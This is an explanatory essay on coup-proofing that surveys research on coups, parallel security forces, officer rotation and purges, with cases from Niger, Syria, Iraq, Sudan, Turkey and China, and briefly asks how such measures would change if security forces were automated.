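# Coup-proofing when security forces are automated

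## Why do rulers fear the forces that protect them?

Rulers fear their own armed forces because soldiers have often removed rulers from power. Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for the measures a ruler takes to make a coup less likely to happen or less likely to succeed. Rulers raise a second armed force to watch the first, move officers between posts before they can build a following, promote people they trust (often from their own ethnic group) and put political officials inside military units. But measures that leave an army too weak to overthrow its ruler may also leave it too weak to defend the country.

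Rulers designed these measures for armies of people. AI systems now do part of the work of soldiers and police and will probably do more of it. Which of the measures would still work, and whom would they protect?

### What counts as a coup

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting ruler. This definition follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies before settling on its own. The attempt must be illegal, which excludes ordinary political pressure, such as a Thai general bluntly advising his prime minister to step down in 2008. It must also be overt, because plots and rumours are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them to justify a crackdown. It must come from inside the state, which excludes rebellions, popular revolutions and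 foreign invasions. A mutiny over food rations is not a coup either, because the soldiers are not trying to replace the ruler. An attempt can count as a coup even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule the Soviet coup of 1991 failed, since its leaders kept Mikhail Gorbachev out of power for only three days.

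In a self-coup, a ruler who came to power legally uses illegal means to keep or extend that power, for instance by closing parliament and ruling by decree. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 such events from their list because the ruler was the one seizing power. Coup-proofing protects the person in office but does not in itself protect the constitution. A ruler with nothing to fear from the army may even find a self-coup easier.

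An automated security force is a military or police force in which AI systems do much of the work that armed people used to do. Today's forces are only partly automated, so the term describes a possible future more than any existing force.

### How often coups happen

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. The attempts took place in 94 states, with 169 in Africa, 145 in the Americas and 12 in Europe. They peaked in the mid-1960s and became rarer afterwards, but 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeded.

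Counts that run to 2026 are less certain. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations crisis manual for US officials, gives a total of more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. If that total continues the same list, there have been a little over two attempts a year since 2010, compared with an average of more than seven a year before. This is uncertain because the manual's link for the number leads to the 2011 article, which stops at 457. Powell and Thyne also announced in late August 2026 that substantial revisions to their data were coming.

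The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists many more events: 1,161 from 1945 to early 2026, comprising 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The two lists differ in scope, as the Cline Center includes self-coups and events started by rebels and other non-military actors. Excluding conspiracies, about 54 per cent of its coups succeeded, which is close to the older figure of one in two. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the Cline Center used Powell and Thyne's data as one of its sources.

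*Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a policy paper from the United Nations Development Programme, lists eleven successful military coups in nine African countries between 2020 and April 2026.

For dictators in particular, much of the danger comes from insiders. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites Milan Svolik's finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) counts the end of whole regimes instead, and finds that coups account for roughly a third of the dictatorships that collapsed after the Second World War, more than any other cause. The share is lower partly because many coups replace one leader with another and leave the regime in place.

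Coup-proofing aims to deter officers from attempting a coup, but none of these lists can show a coup that was deterred. Researchers therefore have to infer whether a safeguard works by comparing different countries and years.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. Niger is a recent example. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the Presidential Guard of the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and overthrew him in 2023. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought Tchiani's loyalists across the capital for several hours before the government regained control. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the war against jihadist groups worsens the problem, because junior officers and frontline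 soldiers bear its burdens but have little say in how the generals fight it.

The traditional reasoning is that a ruler facing a serious threat must build a strong army, which then becomes a threat to the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev tested this reasoning by modeling it as a game between a ruler and a general.

In the model, the ruler first chooses a general and decides how many resources to hand over. Generals differ in competence and in how much they benefit from the existing order, *b*, which ranges from 0 (dead or in prison) to 1 (ruling the country). The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, which lowers the general's payoff by *c*. Finally, whoever is in power faces an outside threat of size *T*, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion at home.

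Relative strength decides each fight. Let *x* be the strength of the army, meaning the general's competence multiplied by the resources. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *x*/(*x* + 1). The army beats the outside threat with probability *x*/(*x* + *T*). A general who stays loyal can therefore expect

*b* · *x*/(*x* + *T*),

while a general who attempts a coup has to win twice, against the ruler and then against the outside threat, and can expect

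*x*/(*x* + 1) · *x*/(*x* + *T*) − *c*.

Comparing the two shows that the general stays loyal only when

*T* ≥ (*x*/*c*) · [*x*/(*x* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

For illustration, suppose *b* is 0.4, *c* is 0.1 and the army has a strength of 4. A coup would then succeed four times in five, and the threshold on the right-hand side would be 12. The general attempts a coup if the outside threat is 4 and stays loyal if it is 20. If the army's strength doubles to 8, the threshold rises to about 31, and the general attempts a coup even when the outside threat is 20.

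As rulers have long feared, a stronger army is harder to keep loyal. But anyone who overthrows a ruler must then face the ruler's enemies. When those enemies are dangerous enough, power is not worth seizing, so the threat that makes a strong army necessary also deters it from a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev show that if the ruler and the general both know how large the threat is, the ruler can always keep the general loyal. The ruler appoints the most competent general available from the groups that benefit most from the regime, and limits the general's resources where necessary. No coup happens in this version of the game, but the army is sometimes weaker than the threat requires.

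Real coups happen because generals, whose job is to assess threats, usually know more about the threat than rulers do. A ruler who believes that the threat is probably small gives the army only enough resources to meet a small one, and gets a loyal army that cannot cope if the estimate was wrong. A ruler who believes that the threat is probably large provides more. If the threat then turns out to be small, the general has a strong army and no enemy worth fearing, and attempts a coup. Even this second ruler is not well defended, because fear of a coup still keeps the army's resources below what a large threat calls for. On this account, the danger comes from uncertainty about the threat rather than from the threat itself.

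The result depends on what happens to a general when the outsiders win. McMahon and Slantchev set that payoff at 0, the same as death or prison. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, disputes this. Soldiers can betray a ruler by staging a coup, but also by declining to fight off an uprising or a rebellion. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers may have little reason to save the ruler. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, more than for the coups those armies might launch. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a large enough threat makes the army loyal, whereas Paine argues that the challengers must be radicals who would destroy the whole ruling elite, officers included, and most challengers are not that radical.

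Madagascar in October 2025 looks more like Paine's version. Young people were protesting about water and electricity cuts and living conditions, not demanding the abolition of the officer corps. According to UNDP, elements of CAPSAT, the army's corps for personnel, administrative and technical services, broke with the government and sided with the protesters on 11 October. The president left the country, and on 14 October CAPSAT announced that it was taking over the armed forces and the state. The same unit used both kinds of disloyalty, which suggests that standing aside can be a step towards a coup as well as an alternative to one.

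### Why a small unit can win

McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge a gap in their formal argument, which they describe as "emphatically not a general model of coups". Their general has complete control of the army, whereas actual plotters control only a few units. Plotters must also prepare in secret, keep one another from backing out, and win over or neutralise all the units that know nothing of the plan. An administrative corps should have no chance against the rest of an army, yet small groups do take over states.

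In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others are going to do. Singh rejects two common views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side and that it is an election in which officers in effect vote for the side they prefer. Singh's explanation comes largely from interviews with people who took part in coup attempts in Ghana.

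If two commanders hear that a coup has begun, each must choose between the plotters and the ruler. If both back the same side, that side wins and both are safe. If they split, their troops may have to kill one another, and the commander on the losing side faces prison or execution. Both care more about avoiding a split than about which side wins, so each tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. A commander who dislikes the plotters will still join them if the other seems about to.

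Coup plotters can win without beating the army if they quickly make victory look certain. This is why they seize the radio or television station, which has little military value. A broadcast reaches every commander at once, and each knows that the others have heard it too. The announcement typically presents the takeover as already complete, and if enough officers believe it, the takeover succeeds.

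One of Singh's cases is the coup in Ghana on 4 June 1979. That morning, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings was in a cell with no troops under his command, on trial for leading a mutiny the month before. Soldiers from the ranks freed him and took him to the broadcasting station, where he announced that the ranks had taken over, although they had not yet done so. Loyal troops under the army commander fought to retake the station, but the commander died in the fighting and the government fell the same day.

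Seizing the state broadcaster does not guarantee that a coup will succeed. On 7 December 2025, a group of soldiers in Benin briefly held the state broadcaster and announced on television that they had removed the president. Loyal forces retook the station by mid-morning, and Nigeria sent air and ground support at the government's request. UNDP attributes the failure partly to Benin's stronger institutions. Singh's account would suggest examining what officers watching that morning expected to happen next, which is much harder to measure.

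### What the safeguards take for granted

If Singh is right, a ruler can influence what officers want or what they expect from one another. Traditional methods do one or both. Money and promotions give officers a reason to prefer the ruler. A rival force across the city gives them a reason to expect a fight. Rotating officers breaks up the friendships through which a plotter might sound out a colleague.

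All of these methods assume that armed force consists of people. Plotters have to recruit them, and every approach is a risk because the person approached may report it. People also talk, so a ruler with informers can hear of a plot before it starts. And they can refuse to act. A company that will not leave its barracks can make a coup or a self-coup fail, or leave a ruler without protection when crowds fill the streets, as Paine's argument implies.

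An automated security force would have far fewer people to recruit, overhear or persuade. That might free rulers from fearing their own guards, or it might give the guards' power to whoever controls the software.

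## Do parallel security forces prevent coups?

A ruler who cannot rely on the army can divide armed power among separate forces so that each can block a coup by another. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The added force may be a presidential guard, a militarised police force, a party militia or an armed intelligence service. Coups against rulers who counterbalance fail more often, but there is much less evidence that counterbalancing reduces the number of attempts, and creating a new force may itself provoke one.

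### How a second army blocks the first

The best-known account, Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), examines how the governments of Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia became so hard to overthrow from within. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in November 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, both still ruled when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

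In Quinlivan's account, a parallel army only has to be able to fight disloyal units around the few places that plotters must seize, so it has to be stationed near those places. It does not have to match the regular army in size or be able to win a civil war against it. It must answer to the ruler through a channel that bypasses the defence ministry, since otherwise a chief of staff who joined a plot could order it to stay in its barracks. It needs the same kinds of weapons as the army, so that regular officers have to take it into account when they judge a coup's chances. Its own members must also believe that they could win.

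Erica De Bruin, a political scientist whose work supplies much of the statistical evidence, uses a similar test. She counts a force as a counterweight if it reports to the regime independently of the military chain of command and has access to the centres of power that coups target, according to Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*.

By 1998 all three of Quinlivan's states had parallel forces equipped to fight an army.

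| Country | Regular ground forces | Main parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3 armoured, 5 mechanised and 1 airborne brigades | National Guard: 3 mechanised and 5 infantry brigades |
| Iraq | 3 armoured, 3 mechanised and 12 infantry divisions | Republican Guard: 2 armoured, 3 mechanised and 1 infantry divisions; Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades; Special Forces: 2 brigades |
| Syria | 6 armoured and 3 mechanised divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division; Special Forces: 1 division |

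In Saudi Arabia, much of the protection against coups comes from where forces are stationed. In the 1970s the kingdom decided to station the regular army in new military cities along its borders and invasion routes. The National Guard got garrisons at Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, which put it between the army and the capital. The Guard also recruits from the tribes that stood by Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, when some of his own warriors revolted in 1929. Pilots could in principle fly over the Guard's garrisons, but the Saudi air force commonly limits the range of training flights by restricting their fuel.

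Iraq's Republican Guard protected the regime, but Saddam Hussein also needed it to fight Iran. When the Iran-Iraq War began in 1980, the Guard was a single large brigade, which he had filled with party members and increasingly with men from his home town, Tikrit. He held it back from the invasion, then sent it to help take the city of Khorramshahr when the army could not, while one unit returned to Baghdad to protect the regime. The Guard had about seven brigades by 1986, and it grew to 28 after a meeting in March 1987 at which Iraq's leaders reportedly discussed the possibility of defeat. Tikrit could not supply that many men, so the Guard took in college students and competent officers from across the country. This made it the best part of the Iraqi army but a less certain protector of the regime. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam created the Special Republican Guard, whose tasks included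 protecting the core of the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

In Syria, a parallel force itself threatened the ruler. Asad gave his brother Rifaat command of the Defence Companies, which grew to four brigades and received the newest tanks first. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. Rifaat had the largest force in Damascus, and Asad brought in the Special Forces and parts of an armoured division whose commanders had personal ties to him. The two sides faced each other in the capital from late February to the end of March 1984. Religious leaders of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's units. Rifaat backed down after the brothers met, and Asad later sent him abroad and reduced the Defence Companies to an ordinary army division with ordinary pay. Asad survived because he had other parallel forces that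 Rifaat did not control.

Rulers divide their intelligence services for the same reason. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the only security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, nearly overthrew the government despite poor planning and little political support. Iraq then created more agencies with overlapping duties, including a 5,000-member military security service with enough agents to watch every formation. Quinlivan compares the result to a market with several sellers of security and one demanding buyer. An agency that hides a plot risks having a rival report it.

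Quinlivan also explains why a second army might discourage officers from attempting a coup. Well-trained officers plan for the worst case, in which they have to defeat the second army, so they conclude that they need several times its strength. They must then bring more units into the plot, which raises the risk that an informer hears of it. On this reasoning, counterbalancing should reduce the number of attempts as well as the number that succeed.

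The three regimes' survival is weak evidence for that prediction, because Quinlivan chose them for having survived. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, points out that many earlier studies had the same problem and so could not establish whether counterbalancing or something else had kept the ruler in office. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of coups across the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing ends runs of successive coups and helps rulers stay in power longer, but that the general risk of a coup remains high during those longer reigns.

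### What the statistics show

Comparing countries with and without parallel forces is hard because rulers do not adopt them at random. *Coup-proofing and civil war*, a research review by Sudduth (2016), quotes a 2005 finding by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer that leaders who perceive a high risk of a coup "almost always" divide their armed forces. Rulers also copy one another. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, by Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, used data from 1976 to 2005 and found that a state's level of counterbalancing follows that of other states with a similar history of coups. Having the same type of regime had no such clear effect.

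Rulers who fear a coup are more likely to build parallel forces, so the countries with the most such forces tend to be those where a coup was already likely, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who do not. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003), Belkin and Schofer tried to separate the underlying danger from the measures a ruler takes against it. They estimated coup risk from the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and the record of past coups. They also warned that coups can be rare even in a high-risk country. A decade without a coup may mean that nobody wants one, or that many officers do but cannot see how to carry it out.

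The studies disagree even with such controls. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) tested two measures of counterbalancing. According to Sudduth's summary, coups were rarer and less successful where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but the number of military organisations made no difference.

A simple count of forces gives a tiny guard the same weight as a whole army, so researchers often use an "effective number", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the troops. If two forces each have half the troops, the effective number is 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or 2. If an army has 90 per cent and a guard has 10 per cent, it is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

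Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argue that dividing the armed forces lowers the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which further division may raise the risk again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 support this pattern for coup attempts but not for whether the attempts succeed.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that rulers who counterbalanced the military with parallel security forces were less likely to lose power once a coup began, but did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

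I would expect part of the disagreement to come from what each study measured.

De Bruin's later work uses the State Security Forces dataset, which *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes. The dataset covers 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and draws on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. It records how each force was supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed, so researchers can distinguish a guard that answers to the president and lives beside the palace from a force that merely appears on a list. De Bruin's results are therefore the better guide to forces that could stop a coup.

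The two findings have opposite implications for a ruler's risk of being overthrown. The chance that a coup removes a ruler in a given year is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. In an invented example, soldiers attempt a coup in 4 per cent of years and half of the attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year. If a guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent, the risk drops to 1.2 per cent. But if creating the guard pushes the chance of an attempt to 7 per cent in its first year, the risk that year is 2.1 per cent, slightly higher than before. The ruler benefits only after surviving the first year or two.

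De Bruin attributes the danger to soldiers' resentment at seeing money, equipment and status go to a rival force. The soldiers also have a reason to act quickly, because the rival will be harder to beat once it has finished training. But according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's chapter-by-chapter review of De Bruin's 2020 book, De Bruin concedes that rulers may raise new forces because they sense a coup coming, in which case the new force would be a result of the danger rather than its cause.

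The finding about coup success is more reliable because it compares coups that soldiers had already launched. Plotters who go ahead against a well-guarded ruler are presumably better prepared than average, which would make counterweights look less effective than they are.

De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to find out why counterweights work. The cases best supported the explanation that members of a counterweight have their own reasons to fight. A new military government may disband a presidential guard or fold it into the army, and the plotters cannot credibly promise otherwise, because nothing would hold them to the promise once they were in power. There was less support for the explanation that separate forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate because their commanders seldom meet.

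In Singh's account of coups, commanders care more about ending up on the same side than about which side wins. But guards who expect to lose their jobs, or worse, if the coup succeeds may resist even when the plotters seem to be ahead. Other commanders who know this can no longer assume that the coup will succeed. This effect depends on the guards having something of their own to lose, which might not be true of rival AI systems.

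The type of force also seems to matter. When De Bruin separated new forces by type, popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Four case studies partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita in Mali built a popular militia and fell to a coup in 1968. But Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana built a presidential guard and was overthrown in 1966. Four cases are too few to settle which types are safer, and relying on these results to choose one would be a considerable risk.

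The timing of a new parallel force may matter more than its type. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines how dictators manage to split up their armed forces despite the risk that the army will retaliate, focusing on the period after a failed coup. A failed coup shows the ruler who was disloyal and leaves the plotters dead, jailed or in flight. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in the *British Journal of Political Science*, found that dictators' personal power grows by large and rapid steps after a failed coup, partly because the attempt reveals disloyalty. Rulers usually purge officers then too. If they also create new forces, they do so when the army is least able to object, which may reduce the danger De Bruin identifies in the first year.

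### The same guard in 2023 and 2026

Niger's Presidential Guard faced two tests in three years, with opposite results. On 26 July 2023 the Guard, under General Tchiani, detained President Bazoum, the man it existed to protect. It was already at the palace, so it did not need to fight its way there. The next day the army command announced its support, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly confrontation between the forces. Singh's account would predict that choice. Neither the regular army nor any other force near the palace had a particular stake in Bazoum's survival.

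After the coup, the Guard's privileges grew. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) describes Niger as having two armies, the Guard and everyone else. The Guard received the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units in the south-west and along the borders lost men to the Islamic State's Sahel branch and to JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate. One warning came in 2025 when, according to Ben Hammou in allAfrica, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over living conditions and short supplies, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. In another, a junior officer confronted General Moussa Salaou Barmou, a leading member of the junta, over how the war was being fought.

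The mutiny in Niger's capital, Niamey, began at about 1 a.m. on 29 August 2026 at Base 101, the air base beside the city's airport. This account comes from *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport* (Ehigiator, 2026), which relies largely on the news agency AFP. Shooting went on until daybreak. Soldiers blocked access to the palace and to national television, and one state channel went off the air for just over an hour. Rebels tried to enter the palace, but the Presidential Guard pushed them back. The Guard then retook the base with Russian help, and several rebels died.

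By most accounts the rebels were young soldiers from the front. The Russians belonged to the Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry. It has 200 to 300 fighters in Niger and its headquarters is just south of the base. Russia's ambassador said Niger had simply asked for help. Algeria's president later said his country had sent fighter jets to help stop the coup.

The episode fits De Bruin's findings closely. Favouring the Guard did not prevent an attempt and probably helped cause one, but the attempt failed at the palace. The Guard was not the only reason it failed. Foreign troops helped the Guard retake the base, and coups that start in the lower ranks fail more often than those led by generals, whatever forces the ruler has.

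Tchiani responded fairly cautiously. On 11 September he replaced Barmou, by then chief of staff, with Mamane Sani Kiaou, and the authorities arrested a former defence minister, Kalla Moutari. According to allAfrica's analysis, replacing generals does little for soldiers who lack ammunition and reinforcements. Sending the Guard to the front would help them but leave the palace exposed.

Other rulers have faced the same choice. Powell (2017) begins with the 2012 coup in Mali, where soldiers complained that President Amadou Toumani Touré was not giving them the means to fight a rebellion in the north. Touré rejected the charge, and his effort to calm a mutiny at an army base then led to a largely unplanned coup. Powell connects the coup to a wider pattern in Africa, in which the capital stays stable while the countryside falls into chaos. A ruler may be able to tolerate a war in the provinces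 for years, but the soldiers fighting it can threaten him if they come to the capital.

### When the forces turn on each other

A failed coup usually ends within a day or two, but it may last longer in a country with two armies. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight to the army makes this more likely. Her book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

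Sudan is the worst recent case, although its war did not begin as an ordinary coup. In 2013 President Omar al-Bashir turned militias from the Darfur war into the Rapid Support Forces, under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, and came to rely on them as protection against the army. But in April 2019, with crowds outside the military headquarters, the army and the Rapid Support Forces both abandoned him. In October 2021 they overthrew the civilian-led government together. They then disagreed over how quickly the Rapid Support Forces should merge into the army and who would command them, and on 15 April 2023 went to war in central Khartoum. The war has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

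Russia's Wagner Group, a private military company, mutinied two months later for a similar reason. The defence ministry had ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On 23 June Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, began a revolt. His men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft on the way. Few Russian ground units tried to stop it. Prigozhin called off the revolt the next day, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal, and died in a plane crash that August. The Africa Corps, which fought in Niamey in 2026 and is under the ministry's command, took over much of Wagner's business in Africa.

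In both countries, the fighting followed an attempt to bring the parallel force under regular command. A separate chain of command allows a parallel force to resist the army, and its leaders have strong reasons to defend that independence when the government tries to end it. A ruler who creates such a force by decree may therefore be unable to abolish it the same way. Asad was able to do so in 1984 because he had other forces in Damascus and his brother was willing to go into exile.

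The harm done by rival intelligence services falls mostly on the public. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Chestnut Greitens compared Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule and found that the rulers who feared coups most built fragmented services and staffed them from a narrow social group. Such services gather poorer intelligence, because rival agencies keep information from one another and officers from a narrow group know few people outside it. An agency that cannot tell which individuals are organising against the government tends to arrest, torture and kill more widely. Competition makes this violence worse, since each agency wants to look more zealous than its rivals. Quinlivan's market for security may therefore give rulers little useful intelligence, even when the agencies are very active.

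Taiwan's government instead brought its competing services under central coordination in the early 1950s, and over time it relied more on surveillance and informers and less on killing. A unified service is better at finding opponents among the public, but it also puts one chief in a position to attempt a coup, as Iraq's security chief Nazim Kzar did in 1973.

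## What do rotation, vetting and purges achieve?

Besides relying on rival forces, rulers manage officers individually. They move them between posts, promote the ones they trust, remove the ones they doubt and pay the others well enough to have something to lose. Each method makes a plot harder to organize. The statistical evidence is strongest for purges, but even that is hard to interpret because rulers tend to purge when they are already fairly safe.

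### What each method does to a plotter

An officer planning a coup needs troops who will follow an illegal order and colleagues who will keep a secret. Rotation moves officers on before they can build that trust. Niger shows the risk of leaving a commander in place. General Tchiani had led the Presidential Guard for twelve years, according to allAfrica, when it followed him in the 2023 coup. The effect of rotation alone is hard to measure, because most armies also move officers for ordinary career reasons.

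Vetting happens earlier, before an officer has a command to misuse. Rulers look at family, party record and past postings, often at ethnic group, and may also consider whom a person knows. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, cites research on China showing that civilian officials with extensive military ties, such as those formed by serving beside several officers in the same region, are significantly less likely to reach the Communist Party's highest bodies. This kind of vetting doesn't require rulers to guess a person's private views, which are hard to judge because anyone who wants a promotion has a reason to seem loyal.

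A purge cuts an officer off from colleagues and subordinates. In Sudduth's account, a dismissed general no longer attends the meetings where senior officers could sound one another out, and can no longer hand out promotions or rewards. Former friends keep away for fear of being purged next. Many rulers purge in public for this reason. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting in 2013. In Singh's terms, everyone in the room sees that nobody objected, and knows that the others saw it too.

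Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* warns that dismissed rivals who avoid prison may return to threaten the ruler. In January 2026, for example, Burkina Faso's government named Paul-Henri Damiba, the military ruler overthrown in 2022, as an organiser of a new plot.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, pay and privileges give a general more to lose by increasing *b*, his benefit from the existing order. In the earlier example of an army of strength 4, raising *b* from 0.4 to 0.65 through better pay lowers the threat needed to keep him loyal from 12 to 2. Larger military budgets are also associated with fewer successful coups, but budget figures don't show who received the money. In Niger, frontline soldiers resented the Guard's privileges.

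### When dictators purge

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge when they least fear a coup, because a purge warns its victims, who may then stage one. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. In Uganda in 1971, Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote after Obote tried to weaken him.

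Sudduth models this as a game with two periods. Officers could overthrow the ruler now with probability *p*₁ or later with probability *p*₂. The ruler chooses how hard to purge, *c*, which cuts the officers' later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The purge does not weaken them at once, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while and their replacements need time to take control. The officers therefore put up with a purge only if

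*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂/(1 + *c*).

Suppose the officers have a 20 per cent chance of a successful coup now and expect a 50 per cent chance later. The ruler can purge up to *c* = 1.5, which lowers the later chance to 20 per cent, so the officers gain nothing by acting early. If their chance now is 45 per cent, the ruler can carry out only a very small purge, up to about *c* = 0.11. A ruler in serious danger may therefore wait to purge until the officers are temporarily weak.

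To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. A purge meant dismissing, demoting or replacing officers who were popular with their peers, critical of the ruler's policies or suspected of plotting. Sudduth left out the punishment of officers who had fought a new ruler during the coup itself, because including it would have made the result trivial. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

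Nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so Sudduth used two substitutes. The first was whether the ruler had taken power in a coup. A successful coup shows that the new ruler has enough armed support, which discourages others from trying again soon. Rulers who took power this way were less likely to fall to another coup for roughly their first three years, and more likely than other dictators to carry out purges during roughly their first six. They often purged people who had helped them take power. Dictators who came to power by other means purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest. The second substitute was a statistical estimate of each year's risk compared with the country's usual level. When the estimate was unusually low, rulers purged more often and removed higher-ranking officers.

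The first result is more convincing, because it is usually clear whether someone took power in a coup. The second relies on an estimate of coup risk based on factors such as economic growth and military spending, which may also affect purges in ways unrelated to that risk. News reports also miss quiet removals, and Sudduth had to drop ten countries, including North Korea, for lack of information.

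Sudduth later extended the records, and *Purging militaries* (Sudduth, 2020) covers 1,007 purges by 566 leaders. Sudduth reports in the 2026 article that a purge within the past three years lowers the likelihood of a successful removal attempt by nearly 13 per cent. Some of that reduction may come from timing, because rulers who choose a safe moment to purge would probably have been safer than usual anyway.

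### Purges in Mali, Turkey and China

Mali's military government arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel after a reported coup attempt in August 2025. At the end of December it forced several senior officers, including a former intelligence chief, to retire. Sudduth suggests that a failed coup, like a successful one, shows that the ruler is strong and leaves the officers temporarily weaker. That would explain why removals can continue for months after the arrests.

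Turkey did the same on a far larger scale. Soldiers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on 15 July 2016, and by the end of the month the government had dismissed 149 generals and admirals, about two in five. Under the state of emergency that followed, it also dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, many of them teachers, police officers and judges. The government described them as followers of Fethullah Gülen, the cleric it blamed for the coup attempt, or as linked to terrorism. Critics said the dismissals included many people who could not have taken part.

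China's purges did not follow any known coup attempt. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who had gone missing or may have been purged. The evidence for the 65 is weaker, mainly that they missed meetings they should have attended. Of the 47 officers who held three-star rank in 2022 or reached it later, 41 are in one of these two groups.

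The most senior was Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang on 24 January 2026. On 28 August the state removed him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, from the commission, leaving only Xi Jinping and one other active member, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the party leadership expelled both men from the party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported the official findings that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken bribes for help with promotions.

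Analysts disagree about the motive for Xi's purges. The army's newspaper wrote that the expulsions had removed a "major hidden political danger" (The New Indian Express, *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece*, 2026). James Char, a Singapore-based scholar, said that Xi was now in a stronger position (The Straits Times, *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). But an analysis in the China Leadership Monitor, based on the careers of more than three dozen dismissed officers, concluded that Xi mainly wanted an army readier for war. Fravel also thinks dissatisfaction with performance was a major factor, alongside corruption and loyalty (*Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, 2026). Accusations of bribery do not settle the question, because a general who sells promotions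 is both corrupt and building a following.

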